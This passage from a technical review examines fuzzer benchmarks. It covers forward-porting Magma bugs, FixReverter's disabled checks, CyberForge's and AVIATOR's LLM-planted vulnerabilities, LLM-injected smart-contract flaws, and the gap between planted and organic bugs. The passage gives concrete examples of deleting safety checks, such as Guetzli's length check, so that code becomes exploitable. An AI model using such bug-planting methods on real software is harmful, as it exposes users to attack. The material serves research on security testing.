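Forward-porting is supposed to let a benchmark keep up with new versions of its programs. Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*. They chose 32 Magma bugs that each had a public proof of vulnerability, which they found triggered the bug in the original faulty version but not in the fixed one. They then undid each fix in several later versions of the program and ran the proof again.

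Reversing the fixes automatically with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code, failed on the latest version of every program. Undoing them by hand worked for 24 of the 32 bugs (75%) in versions from around the time of Magma's release or the original fix, but for only 17 (53%) in the latest versions, mostly from 2024. For the other 15, the researchers looked for later changes that also blocked the bug and undid those too, which revived nine more.

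| Program | Bugs tested | Revived by undoing the fix | Revived by undoing other changes too | Not revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libTIFF | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| libxml2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lua | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PHP | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Poppler | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SQLite | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 17 | 9 | 6 |

The figures for each program follow from the study's list of the 15 difficult bugs. CVE-2019-7663, a libTIFF bug among the nine, is doubtful because an earlier version of the study, *In the Magma chamber* (2025), has a table that marks it as not revived.

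Some obstacles were trivial, such as a variable in libTIFF that developers had renamed by adding the suffix `_p`. The old code compiled again once it used the new name. More often, developers had added a second layer of protection. In libxml2, which reads XML files, the original fix for CVE-2016-1840 was a quick repair, and a later change made the program check where the input ends before reading on. Of the 33 changes that blocked a bug, 18 improved how the program checks or processes its input.

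The six failures had different causes. Two libTIFF bugs could be revived until shortly before the latest version, when the project deleted the small tools that the proofs used. For a bug in Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, one of the blocking changes had replaced a data type with a safer one across 14 files. Looking for the next blocking change takes 8 to 13 attempts, and each would have meant undoing the replacement in all 14 files again. The researchers also set a limit of four extra changes per bug. "Not revived" therefore means they gave up or one particular proof no longer worked. Another input might still trigger some of these bugs.

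Riom and colleagues worked for over a year, and sometimes took a week to find a single blocking change. They spent far longer per bug than HexHive, which took 1.8 hours, largely because they required a working proof each time.

Undoing several years of changes also has side effects. After the team revived CVE-2020-15945, Lua failed most of its own tests, and the code for that bug was incompatible with another Lua bug. A program altered this much is no longer a good example of current software. Riom and colleagues suggest revising the benchmark every year, dropping bugs that have become too difficult or disruptive and adding new ones.

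### FixReverter removes code that looks like a fix

Zhang and colleagues automated a narrower task. They read the fixes for 814 vulnerabilities, spending ten minutes on each, and looked for common forms. They based three patterns on 170 of these fixes. The examples below are real fixes, slightly shortened. A plus marks a line that developers added, and a minus marks one they removed.

```c
/* conditional-abort: CVE-2017-7303 */
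+ if (oheader == NULL)
+     continue;
  if (section_match(oheader, iheader))
      return i;

/* conditional-execute: CVE-2017-8392 */
- if ((section->flags & SEC_CODE) == 0)
+ if (symbols != NULL && (section->flags & SEC_CODE) == 0)
  {
      /* code that follows the pointer "symbols" */
  }

/* conditional-assign: CVE-2013-0211 */
+ if (s > max_write)
+     s = max_write;
  return write_data(a, buff, s);
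```

A conditional-abort fix exits the current piece of code when a value is bad. Here it skips an item whose pointer is NULL, meaning it points to nothing. A conditional-execute fix adds a requirement to an existing condition so that the code inside runs only when it is safe. A conditional-assign fix replaces a bad value with a good one, here by reducing a length to the permitted maximum.

FixReverter searches a program for code of these forms. For each match, it determines, without running the program, whether execution can reach that code from the program's starting point and whether the checked value later influences a memory access. If both are true, FixReverter disables the check. In the first example, it changes the condition to `if (0)`, which is never true. Finally, it discards bugs that crash the program on the ordinary seed inputs.

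Zhang and colleagues used FixReverter to build RevBugBench from ten programs that fuzzing researchers often use. The search found 28,005 matches. The analysis eliminated 71% of them, and the seed inputs eliminated another 102, which left 7,910 bugs. About 58% of these are in two programs built from the same library, libxml2, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests.

The analysis approves some removals that can never cause a crash, because it can only estimate what the program might do. It also rejects some that can cause one. When the team planted every conditional-abort match regardless of the analysis, AFL++ found 102 bugs that the analysis had approved and 14 that it had rejected.

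FixReverter sometimes restores an old bug, as it did with CVE-2017-7303. But it removes any check of the right form, including those that programmers wrote from the start. The bugs this creates are synthetic, even though they have the same form as real ones.

### Telling interacting bugs apart

With thousands of checks missing from ten programs, one input can meet the trigger conditions of several bugs at once. To find out which of them caused a crash, Zhang and colleagues run the same input on versions of the program with different checks missing.

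Suppose a crashing input triggers bugs A, B, C and D. The procedure first tries each bug alone, and the program crashes only with A. It then tries the pairs that don't include A, and the program crashes with C and D together. Either A alone or C and D together could therefore have caused the crash. C and D can cause a crash together if C damages data harmlessly and D then leads the program to code that uses that data. The team tried combinations of up to three bugs.

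They ran five fuzzers on each program three times for 24 hours. The table gives each fuzzer's median over the three runs, added up across the ten programs. The last row combines all the runs.

| Fuzzer | Bugs reached | Bugs triggered | Bugs that caused a crash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 1,763 | 545 | 146 |
| Eclipser | 1,595 | 486 | 139 |
| AFL | 1,472 | 437 | 120 |
| libFuzzer | 1,436 | 410 | 115 |
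| FairFuzz | 1,356 | 409 | 108 |
| All together | 1,927 | 638 | 219 |

Of the 219 bugs in the last column, 91 were found by all five fuzzers and 42 by only one. The benchmark can therefore distinguish between fuzzers, and all three measures rank them in the same order. But 219 is less than 3% of the planted bugs. Nobody knows how many of the rest could cause a crash, so RevBugBench doesn't provide a meaningful miss rate.

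Counting combinations adds 221 causes, about as many as the single bugs. Most of these are probably a product of the method, since a real program is unlikely to lack so many checks at once.

Fuzzer rankings sometimes differ between the two benchmarks. FairFuzz did poorly on both, but AFL++, which performed about as well as AFL on most Magma programs, found 22% more bugs than AFL in RevBugBench. The programs differ, and the fuzzer versions may too, so the cause isn't clear.

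### Are these bugs more realistic than LAVA's?

Zhang and colleagues argue that LAVA's bugs don't resemble real ones, because LAVA adds a branch with an unusual condition and puts a fault behind it. They also repeat a concern of LAVA's developers that tools can easily be tuned to this pattern. If so, producing new LAVA bugs does little to prevent overfitting, since the same tuning works on every batch. Zhang and colleagues criticize Apocalypse's chains of conditions on similar grounds.

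A missing check is a more natural mistake than a comparison with a magic value, and FixReverter can remove a check without a recorded run that reaches it. But Zhang and colleagues infer that their bugs are realistic from the form of the fixes, and they didn't test whether the bugs are as hard to find as organic ones. Their patterns also cover only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities they studied, and 85% of the bugs in RevBugBench follow one pattern, conditional-abort. A fuzzer can't easily exploit this, but a tool that reads source code could learn to look for missing checks.

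Magma's bugs are arguably more realistic, because developers made them by accident and they range from memory errors to faulty logic. But they may be easier or harder to find now than they were originally, because the surrounding code has changed.

### What a known bug gives away

Ported bugs are already publicly documented. By Riom and colleagues' count, 112 of the 118 original Magma bugs have a CVE entry, and most of the others have a public bug report. The fix shows which lines were wrong, and the discussion often explains how to trigger the bug. Magma also publishes the faulty code and the condition that triggers each bug.

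Unlike a fuzzer, a language model may have been trained on the CVE entries and the original source code. If it reports that a length check is missing from a libpng function, it may have worked that out from the code or remembered the CVE entry. If it remembered the entry, its score would partly measure memory, which doesn't help in finding a zero-day. Most of FixReverter's bugs have no CVE entry, but a model trained on the original libxml2 source might still notice that a line is missing. Testers need safeguards against remembered answers before they use either benchmark on a model.

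The source code can also reveal the bug. In Magma, a call to `magma_log` stands just before each bug and includes its trigger condition. FixReverter leaves behind `if (0)` and logging code that numbers the bugs. These traces matter little when testing fuzzers, which mostly work with the compiled program. But a model that reads the source could find every bug by searching for the traces, so testers would have to remove them first.

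Ported bugs are also a biased sample, as any list of known vulnerabilities is. The HexHive researchers who ported the bugs favoured recent reports and those marked critical. Hazimeh and colleagues note that most of the reports behind Magma's bugs mention the same small test programs that OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, uses on these libraries, so a fuzzer can reach many of the bugs through those programs. Years of such fuzzing have missed the bugs that remain in these libraries, so a fuzzer probably finds a larger share of the ported bugs than it would of the unknown ones.

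## How do language models plant vulnerabilities, and how is each one checked?

FixReverter can disable a safety check, but it can't show that any input exploits the missing check. A language model can read the surrounding code, pick a check that matters and write an input that exploits its absence. CyberForge does this in C and C++ programs, using Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. Lbath and colleagues built CyberForge to produce training material for AI agents that work on vulnerabilities, not to test those agents. But every bug it accepts has a known location and a working PoV, so testers could also use the bugs as ground truth.

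The programs come from 100 projects in OSS-Fuzz, which supplies a working build for each project and harnesses, the small test programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code. A project qualifies only if its own tests run without supervision, all pass on the unmodified code, and give identical results five times in a row.

### Choosing a place and making the edit

CyberForge has two pipelines. The fuzzer-guided pipeline starts from OSS-Fuzz's records of which functions the harnesses can reach, and ranks those functions by how likely a fault in them is to take effect. A function scores higher if it parses a file or contains a check right next to the operation it protects, and lower if other nearby checks would reject malformed input.

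The model then receives one location, a type of weakness and an instruction to weaken the existing check with one small edit, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It may not edit a second file or add a branch, which rules out triggers like LAVA's. Next, the model writes a PoV, and a fuzzer runs on the altered program for 90 seconds, starting from seed inputs that suit the file format. If neither the PoV nor the fuzzer triggers the bug, CyberForge discards it.

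The agentic pipeline can also plant bugs in code that no harness reaches. It looks for sites in two ways. The first compares the project's functions, by structure and meaning, with functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ code with known CVEs. A close match supplies a place for the bug and a before-and-after example to imitate. The second has several agents explore the code, each looking for one family of weaknesses, and ranks their proposals.

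After the edit, an agent works backwards from the dangerous operation to see whether outside input can still reach it. If it can't, the model gets this analysis and edits the code again. If it can, another agent tries to write a PoV. If that still fails after several retries, the pipeline tries a new edit.

One of the fuzzer-guided bugs is in Guetzli, Google's program for compressing JPEG images. The code below is slightly shortened, and the minus sign marks the line that CyberForge deleted.

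```cpp
  VERIFY_INPUT(marker_len, 2, 65535, MARKER_LEN);
- VERIFY_LEN(marker_len - 2);
  std::string app_str(&data[*pos - 3], marker_len + 1);
```

A JPEG file consists of segments, and each segment records its length. `VERIFY_INPUT` checks that the JPEG format allows this length, and `VERIFY_LEN` checks that the file contains that many bytes. The last line copies the segment. Without `VERIFY_LEN`, a 504-byte file with a recorded segment length of 65,535 bytes makes the program read about 65,000 bytes past the end of the file.

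Lbath and colleagues compare this bug to Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, in which an attacker also declared more data than they sent. They add that a reviewer could easily miss the gap because the code still checks the length once. Guetzli's tests do not detect it either, since the lengths declared in ordinary JPEG files are correct.

### The two-build test

CyberForge builds the program with and without the edit, and keeps the bug only if two conditions hold. The altered program must pass all of the project's own tests, and the proof of vulnerability (PoV) must trigger the bug in the altered program but not in the original, given the same input.

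| Project's tests on the altered program | PoV on the altered program | PoV on the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | not needed | not needed | Rejected: normal testing would expose the bug |
| All pass | No effect | not needed | Rejected: nothing shows that the bug works |
| All pass | Triggers | Triggers | Rejected: the edit did not cause the fault |
| All pass | Triggers | No effect | Accepted |

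The usual evidence that a PoV worked is a sanitizer report. The agentic pipeline also checks that the report shows the expected type of error in the expected place. For flaws that don't corrupt memory, it can rely on other signs, such as an unexpected file or a difference in output between the two builds. A difference in output is weaker evidence, because it shows that the edit changed the program's behaviour but not that the change harms security.

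Ordinary bug injection uses the opposite criterion. *SWE-smith* (2025) presents a system that plants bugs in Python programs to train programming agents. The system accepts an edit if existing tests fail, and *BugPilot* (2025) confirms the same criterion for all of its methods. Failing tests are easy to produce. In the web framework Flask, SWE-smith kept 267 of 402 candidates, and the testing took 14 minutes. But a vulnerability that broke a project's tests would rarely get into a release, so CyberForge needs bugs that the tests miss and separate proof that they exist.

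The strength of the first condition depends on how thorough the tests are. Guetzli has only 10 tests and the median project has 41, so an edit could change the program's normal behaviour without failing any of them. The second condition proves that at least one input triggers the bug, but not that such inputs are rare. LAVA's developers wanted bugs that almost no input triggers, and CyberForge doesn't measure how rare the triggering inputs are.

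### Plausible edits and working bugs

CyberForge made 16,172 attempts and accepted 1,034 bugs, or 6.4%. The fuzzer-guided pipeline produced 643 of them and the agentic pipeline 391. To find out which parts of the agentic pipeline mattered, Lbath and colleagues ran it with some of them removed:

| Version of the agentic pipeline | Edits that compiled and passed the tests | Accepted bugs |
|---|---|---|
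| Single pass | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| With the search for a path from outside input | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| With retries | 77.6% | 3.5% |
| Full workflow | 77.6% | 7.5% |

In about two-thirds of single-pass attempts, the model produced an edit that compiled and passed the tests, but none of these edits led to an accepted bug. A benchmark that relied on the model's description of what it had planted could therefore be full of bugs that nobody has shown to work. A tool that correctly ignored a harmless edit would then lose points.

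However, some of the rejected edits were probably real vulnerabilities that the model failed to trigger. The full workflow got no more edits through the tests than retries alone did, yet it more than doubled the share of accepted bugs. Lbath and colleagues attribute the gain to the steps around the edit rather than to better edits. In both pipelines, the most common cause of failure was a PoV that didn't trigger anything.

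LAVA confirmed a larger share of its candidate bugs than CyberForge because it builds each bug around an input it already has. CyberForge has to find a triggering input after planting the bug. Magma's maintainers face the same problem with old bugs, but they keep unproven bugs in the benchmark, while CyberForge discards them. Every bug in CyberForge's corpus therefore has a known trigger, so its count of misses doesn't include bugs that may be impossible to trigger.

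The corpus is also easier because a vulnerability gets in only if Gemma or a 90-second fuzzing run can trigger it, which excludes those that take more skill or time. For 421 of the bugs, about two-thirds of the fuzzer-guided ones, the PoV replays an input from the fuzzing run. A fuzzer with similar seed inputs should find many of these bugs quickly.

The method is cheap despite the low yield. Electricity for generating the corpus cost $253, or about $0.25 per accepted bug. At hosting companies' prices for running such a model, each bug would have cost $0.42. Lbath and colleagues put the equivalent cost of reconstructing a publicly disclosed vulnerability with two existing systems at $0.87 for SEC-bench and $2.77 for CVE-Genie.

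### What the corpus contains

The accepted bugs are in 80 of the 100 projects. The other 20 include large programs such as the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler system LLVM. At least 67 bugs are in a single numerical library, h3.

Each bug belongs to one of 63 categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw. Four categories account for 57% of the corpus: out-of-bounds reads (194 bugs), off-by-one errors (147), use of null pointers (134), and copies without a size check (111). Another 34 categories have only one or two bugs each. A tester could use the corpus to estimate how well a tool finds out-of-bounds reads, but not how well it finds incorrect authorisation, which has only two examples.

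The median edit adds one line and deletes one. Of the 1,034 edits, 1,025 changed a single file and 944 changed a single block of neighbouring lines. The edits are this small partly because the fuzzer-guided pipeline forbids larger ones.

The original plan, *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (Lbath, 2026), proposed small changes spread across several files, preferably creating flaws that arise from interactions between functions. It also proposed that experts judge the realism of a sample of the bugs. In the finished corpus, only nine edits touch more than one file, and the CyberForge paper reports no expert review.

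The published corpus is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It stores each bug as a separate edit to a specific version of its program, so testers can plant one bug at a time and avoid the interactions that complicated FixReverter's benchmark. But the corpus also describes each flaw, and anyone can reverse an edit to get the fix, so a model trained on the corpus may have memorized the answers, as may happen with Magma.

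### How closely do the edits resemble real fixes?

Lbath and colleagues call their bugs "near-realistic" based on a statistical comparison with 300 fixes for real vulnerabilities from SEC-bench. They counted how many functions each planted edit and each real fix touches, then calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest gap, for any *n*, between the share of planted edits that touch at most *n* functions and the share of real fixes that do. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 90% of planted edits touched at most one function, compared with 73.5% of real fixes, the distance would be at least 0.165.

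The actual distance between the planted edits and real fixes was 0.165. The distance between two groups of real fixes within SEC-bench, 200 from one source and 100 from another, was 0.190. By this measure, the planted edits differ from real fixes slightly less than the two groups of real fixes differ from each other.

The result is less favourable for the number of files and blocks:

| What they counted | Planted edits and real fixes | Two groups of real fixes |
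|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.165 | 0.190 |
| Files | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Separate blocks of changed lines | 0.243 | 0.205 |

The planted edits fall within the normal variation between real fixes on only one of the three measures. Lbath and colleagues also list two measures of size, lines changed and lines added, but give no distances for them. A distance of 0.165 suggests that the two sets differ, because with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a distance above about 0.09 less than one time in twenty.

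More importantly, none of these measures describes how hard a bug is to find, including how deep in the program it lies, what an input must contain to trigger it, or how long a tool needs to find it. Suppose one edit removes a length check from the first function that reads a file, and another removes a check that matters only after the program reads three unusual records in a particular order. Both edits touch one function, one file and one block, so the comparison treats them as the same.

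A fix is also an imperfect guide to how a vulnerability arose. Developers often create vulnerabilities by leaving out a check when they write new code, and the fix shows what they added later. A planted bug that looks like a fix in reverse may sit in more careful code than an organic bug would.

### Judging a bug without running it

An earlier system from the same research group shows how different the success rate looks without a PoV. In *AVIATOR*, Lbath, Amini and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow of nine language-model agents and four conventional software tools that plants a chosen type of weakness in a single function. They based it on interviews with three security researchers, two of them co-authors, about how they would plant a vulnerability by hand.

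One agent describes what the function does, and another lists the safeguards that prevent the weakness. A third rewrites the function to introduce the weakness, guided by four similar before-and-after examples from PrimeVul. Other agents then compare the two versions, reject changes that affect only comments or spacing, and judge whether the weakness is present. They also receive warnings from the static analyser Cppcheck.

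In one example, a function from the remote-desktop software SPICE stores a name in a fixed amount of space. It rejects names that are too long, and its copying routine always adds a zero byte to mark the end of the name. Either safeguard alone prevents a missing end marker, so AVIATOR had to remove both. It deleted the length check and replaced the copying routine with one that may leave out the zero byte, so later code can read past the end of the name.

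Three of the researchers read 100 results for real functions from PrimeVul. They reached a verdict on 97 and found the weakness in 90 of those, a success rate of 93%. On two sets of small artificial programs, the success rates were 95% and 91%, as measured by a formal verification tool, which reasons mathematically about a program's possible runs.

These figures measure something different from CyberForge's 7.5%. A single function from a large program usually can't run on its own, and whether an attacker can reach the flaw depends on the rest of the program. For instance, the function that calls the altered SPICE code might already limit the length of the name. Lbath and colleagues therefore count weaknesses rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. The closest CyberForge figure is the 68% to 78% of edits that compiled and passed the tests, but that is also a different check.

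AVIATOR saves a lot of money by not running the program. It used about $0.44 of electricity per thousand functions, while CyberForge cost roughly $250 per thousand accepted bugs. AVIATOR's output may be good enough for its purpose, which is training a detector that reads single functions. But it is a poor basis for a zero-day test because its bugs are unproven, which makes the count of misses unreliable, as with EvilCoder.

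### Checking that the rest of the program still works

The most detailed record of where planted bugs fail comes from smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out financial agreements automatically. In *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026) chose 14 real contracts in which nine analysis tools had found no vulnerabilities. They asked one small open model which of 49 types of vulnerability it could plant in each contract with a local edit. They asked each question ten times and kept the pairs of contract and vulnerability type for which the answer was yes in more than half of the runs, which left 25 types.

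A second model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then tried each remaining combination ten times under strict rules. For instance, it could change only one function and couldn't add new variables. It produced 997 altered contracts, but only 193 were distinct because the model kept making the same edits. Running it more often would therefore add few new bugs. The 193 contracts then went through four checks:

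| Check | What the altered contract must do | Contracts left |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation and execution | Compile, and run at least one function | 150 |
| Injection | Contain the intended change and obey the editing rules | 89 |
| Business logic | Otherwise behave like the original | 44 |
| Vulnerability | Let an attacker profit through a possible sequence of transactions | 32 |

The final yield was 16.6% of the distinct contracts, or 3.2% of everything the model produced. One person did the last three checks, so the figures depend on that person's judgement.

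In the business-logic check, a human reader rejected half of the contracts that had passed the earlier checks. In one typical failure, a function for shutting down the contract no longer shut it down. A tool could flag such an obviously broken contract without recognising the planted vulnerability. CyberForge relies on each project's tests to catch this kind of damage. Since the earlier checks on the contracts missed it so often, a project with ten tests probably lets some of it through.

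Editing existing code does make the bugs look more natural. Migliaccio and colleagues compared their method with SolidiFI, an older system that inserts ready-made faulty code. To plant a flaw in how a contract identifies its caller, SolidiFI adds separate functions that contain the flaw and leaves the contract's own access check alone, whereas the language model rewrites that check. However, the prompt also requires the model to mark the changed line with the comment "VULN HERE". Testers would have to remove this comment, as they would Magma's logging calls.

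The vulnerabilities that passed validation are mostly simple ones. Missing or weak checks passed most often, while flaws that required changes to the contract's structure or algorithm rarely did. Vulnerabilities also passed more often in short contracts with few branches than in complex ones. Migliaccio and colleagues therefore warn that results on their contracts mainly measure how well a tool finds faulty checks.

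Migliaccio and colleagues also tried a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5, on three of the contracts. Nine of its 25 candidates (36%) passed all the checks, and these were again mostly simple, local flaws. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the task rather than the model's size. But 25 candidates in three simple contracts are weak evidence for this, and they can't show how well a stronger model would do on complex contracts.

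## Are automatically planted bugs easier for fuzzers to find than organic ones?

The developers of planting tools mostly judge realism by appearance, such as whether a planted edit looks like a real fix in reverse. Bundt and colleagues ran fuzzers on programs that held both planted and organic bugs, and compared what the fuzzers found. Three of the five had helped develop LAVA, which makes their largely unfavourable results more credible.

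### How quickly fuzzers find planted bugs

Bundt and colleagues chose 16 challenges from the Rode0day contest, based on ten open-source programs, and added the four LAVA-M programs. LAVA planted the bugs in 14 of the 16 challenges, Apocalypse planted them in one, and people wrote them by hand in the other.

The eight fuzzers tested were AFL, AFL++, FairFuzz, honggfuzz, Eclipser, Ankou, Angora and QSYM. The first five were also tested on Magma or RevBugBench. Angora tracks the input bytes that influence each comparison, and QSYM pairs AFL with symbolic execution.

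Six of the eight experiments used 24-hour runs under different conditions, such as withholding the source code or giving the fuzzers more processors. In the other two, the fuzzers ran for 7 and 28 days, using about two-thirds of the total 733,000 processor hours. Not every fuzzer was in every experiment, but all started from the same seed inputs.

Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs in the Rode0day challenges. Most of the bugs they missed were in the JPEG decoder, whose 97 coverage bugs may be impossible to trigger. Excluding that program, the fuzzers found 827 of 881 bugs, or 94%. QSYM found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 challenges.

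Bundt and colleagues measured a bug's difficulty by the median time fuzzers took to find it. They called a program easy if the typical time was under five minutes, and hard otherwise.

| Programs | Median time to find a bug |
|---|---|
| LAVA-M, easy | about 60 seconds |
| Rode0day, easy | about 240 seconds |
| Rode0day, hard | about 3 hours |

These medians exclude bugs that no fuzzer found, so they probably understate the difficulty of the hard programs. Even so, three hours is short for a fuzzing run. The newer LAVA modes made the bugs harder to find, but not by much. Hand-written bugs took about as long to find as those from the improved LAVA. The Apocalypse bugs took longer, but there were only four.

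Bundt and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using LAVA-M and the easy Rode0day programs to compare fuzzers, because modern fuzzers find their bugs too quickly and reliably.

### A list of constants makes most of the difference

AFL found far more planted bugs when it had a dictionary of constants taken from the program. In a subset of the 24-hour experiments, it found 15 of 861 without the dictionary and 655 with it.

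A fuzzing dictionary is a list of values for the fuzzer to insert into its inputs. AFL's documentation recommends dictionaries for wordy formats such as HTML and SQL, where random changes to single bytes rarely produce a valid keyword. A tester can also use a standard tool to extract all the constants from a compiled program, including LAVA's magic values, and give them to the fuzzer as a dictionary.

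Suppose a file has 1,000 possible positions and the program contains 1,000 constants. There are a million ways to put one constant in one position, so a fuzzer that tries 1,000 random combinations a second needs about 17 minutes on average to hit the right one, compared with 136 years for blind guessing.

LAVA's developers described giving fuzzers a dictionary, or list of constants, in 2016, but according to Bundt and colleagues nobody had done this in a LAVA-M evaluation. A paper that compared a new fuzzer with plain AFL on LAVA-M could therefore report a large improvement even if a dictionary would have helped AFL just as much. Bundt and colleagues also note that most fuzzing papers don't report whether the fuzzers had a dictionary.

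### How a complicated trigger becomes a simple one

LAVA's multi-DUA mode, in which a trigger combines three values from the input, was supposed to prevent such shortcuts. One of these bugs, in `tcpdump`, takes effect when

*x* × *y* − *z* = 0xe2d6e451,

where *x*, *y* and *z* are four-byte values from a network packet. Multiplying two unknowns makes the equation nonlinear, which is generally harder for an equation solver, but several fuzzers avoided the multiplication by setting values to 0 or 1. If *x* is 0, the answer is *z* = 0x1d291baf. If *y* is 1 and *z* is 0, the answer is *x* = 0xe2d6e451, which requires no calculation at all, since that constant is in the dictionary. Bundt and colleagues think this is probably how AFL found the bug.

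The equation slowed some fuzzers down. AFL found the bug only in the seven-day experiments, after a median of about three days, because it had to guess all three values correctly. QSYM's median was a little over two hours and Angora's was about 100 seconds. The equation is therefore an obstacle for fuzzers that guess but not for those that can work out which bytes matter.

### The fuzzers found no organic bugs

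The versions of `file`, SQLite and `tcpdump` in the Rode0day challenges also contained at least 50 publicly reported organic bugs. Bundt and colleagues expected their fuzzers to find some of these, but the fuzzers found none.

| Program | Planted bugs | Planted bugs found | Reported organic bugs | Organic bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `file` | 72 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| SQLite | 56 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
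| `tcpdump` | 76 | 59 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 204 | 155 | 50 | 0 |

The fuzzers found 76% of the planted bugs. If organic bugs were equally easy to find, the same fuzzers should have found about 38 of the 50 organic bugs. Taken at face value, the results show that detection rates on planted bugs do not carry over at all to organic bugs in the same program.

To find out why, the researchers collected triggering inputs for 35 of the organic bugs and recorded which code each input executed. They counted basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches. In SQLite, the inputs executed 10,454 blocks, and no fuzzer reached 3,507 (34%) of them in any experiment. In `file`, the fuzzers missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks (0.7%), yet found none of the bugs.

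These percentages are a rough guide to how close the fuzzers came. An input that triggers a bug also executes unrelated code, so a fuzzer wouldn't necessarily need to reach all the missing blocks. In `file`, however, the few missing blocks seem to have been decisive. Two of its bugs lay behind text comparisons that the fuzzers could not satisfy.

### Distance from the main path

Bundt and colleagues suspected that the planted bugs were in the wrong places. They defined a program's main path as the edges, or steps from one block of code to the next, whose median discovery time across all fuzzers and experiments was less than an hour. The discovery of new code typically slowed sharply after about an hour.

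They then counted the smallest number of edges between the main path and each planted bug in `file`, SQLite and `tcpdump`. Of the 204 bugs, 172 were at most one edge away, including every bug in `file`. The rest, apparently all in SQLite, were up to about 200 edges away.

If the 32 distant bugs were all in SQLite, 24 of its 56 planted bugs were close to the main path. The fuzzers also found 24 bugs in SQLite. The paper doesn't report whether these are the same 24, but the match suggests that fuzzers have trouble finding distant bugs, whether planted or organic.

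The researchers also examined two of the organic bugs in `file` by hand. To reach either bug from the main path, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions outside that path. Two bugs are a very small sample, but they contrast clearly with the 72 planted bugs in the same program.

LAVA places its bugs along a recorded run of the program, so the seed inputs lead straight to them. *SAVIOR* (2019) had already found that every fuzzer it tested on LAVA-M reached the code with the planted bugs almost instantly, though the fuzzers differed in how many of the bugs they could trigger. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), however, had described the LAVA-M bugs as highly complex and deep in the program.

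### Linear and exponential search costs

Bundt and colleagues argue that the effort needed to find bugs grows linearly for planted bugs but exponentially for organic ones. They rely on *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), which studied the effect of adding machines to a search. Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 programs and recorded the time of each discovery. They then simulated adding machines by compressing the timeline. For example, twice as many machines would make each discovery in half the time.

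"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" found that twice as many machines find the same bugs twice as fast, but that finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. In its hypothetical example, Google stops finding new bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five more. After Google fixes these, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most about five others.

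A simple model shows how both results can hold. Suppose a random input has a 1 in a million chance of triggering the easiest bug, 1 in 2 million for the next, 1 in 4 million for the one after that, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs per hour halves the expected time to find any particular bug. But in a fixed amount of time, a fuzzer can expect to find only about one more bug with each doubling.

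A planted bug beside the main path resembles a bug that the fuzzer already has a fairly high chance of finding, so adding machines quickly helps. Bundt and colleagues argue that a bug far from the main path is different because the fuzzer must first discover a series of new places in the code, each harder to reach than the last.

Distance from known code is a plausible measure of difficulty, but Bundt and colleagues didn't establish an exponential relation between the two. Böhme and Falk measured how the number of discoveries grows with the number of machines, not how search time grows with distance. A fuzzer saves each input that reaches new code and builds on it, so some long routes may be a series of easy steps. Conversely, a single difficult comparison, such as one of those in `file`, can stop a fuzzer close to the main path.

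### Was the comparison fair?

Fuzzers found 155 planted bugs and no organic ones, but this result exaggerates how much easier planted bugs are to find, because many of the organic bugs had little or no chance of being found.

Most of the organic bugs need a sanitizer to reveal them, but Bundt and colleagues switched sanitizers off because LAVA's bugs crash the program without one. In Magma's terms, the fuzzers may have triggered some organic bugs without detecting them.

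The 17 `tcpdump` bugs with known triggering inputs required different command-line options from the ones used in the contest. With the contest's options, the program never runs the faulty code, whatever network traffic it reads, so no fuzzer could have found those bugs.

That leaves 14 bugs in SQLite and 4 in `file`, out of the 35 organic bugs with known triggering inputs. Two of the `file` bugs needed a sanitizer, so the fuzzers had a fair chance at no more than 16 of the 35. The true number may be far lower, because the paper doesn't report how many of the SQLite bugs needed a sanitizer.

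The remaining evidence still suggests that planted bugs are easier for fuzzers to find. In SQLite, the fuzzers found 43% of the planted bugs and none of the 14 organic ones. If they had a 43% chance of finding each organic bug, independently of the others, they would miss all 14 only about once in 2,500 times. If only five of the 14 were detectable without a sanitizer, they would miss all five about 6% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence of a difference. In `file`, the fuzzers found all 72 planted bugs but neither of the two organic bugs they could have detected.

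A later test of `file`'s organic bugs used FuzzBench, a platform for comparing fuzzers (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021, *FuzzBench*). Bundt and colleagues report that much-improved versions of AFL++ and honggfuzz occasionally found three of the four organic bugs, but never more than one in a 24-hour run. In the original experiments, QSYM's median run found 69 of the 72 planted bugs in the same program. Fuzzers could find most of the organic bugs, but much less easily than the planted ones.

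### Years of fuzzing leave the hard bugs behind

The organic bugs were also an unusual selection. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing `file` for years before the experiments, and developers had fixed the bugs it found, leaving those that such fuzzing had missed. LAVA's bugs were new, so nobody had yet removed the easy ones.

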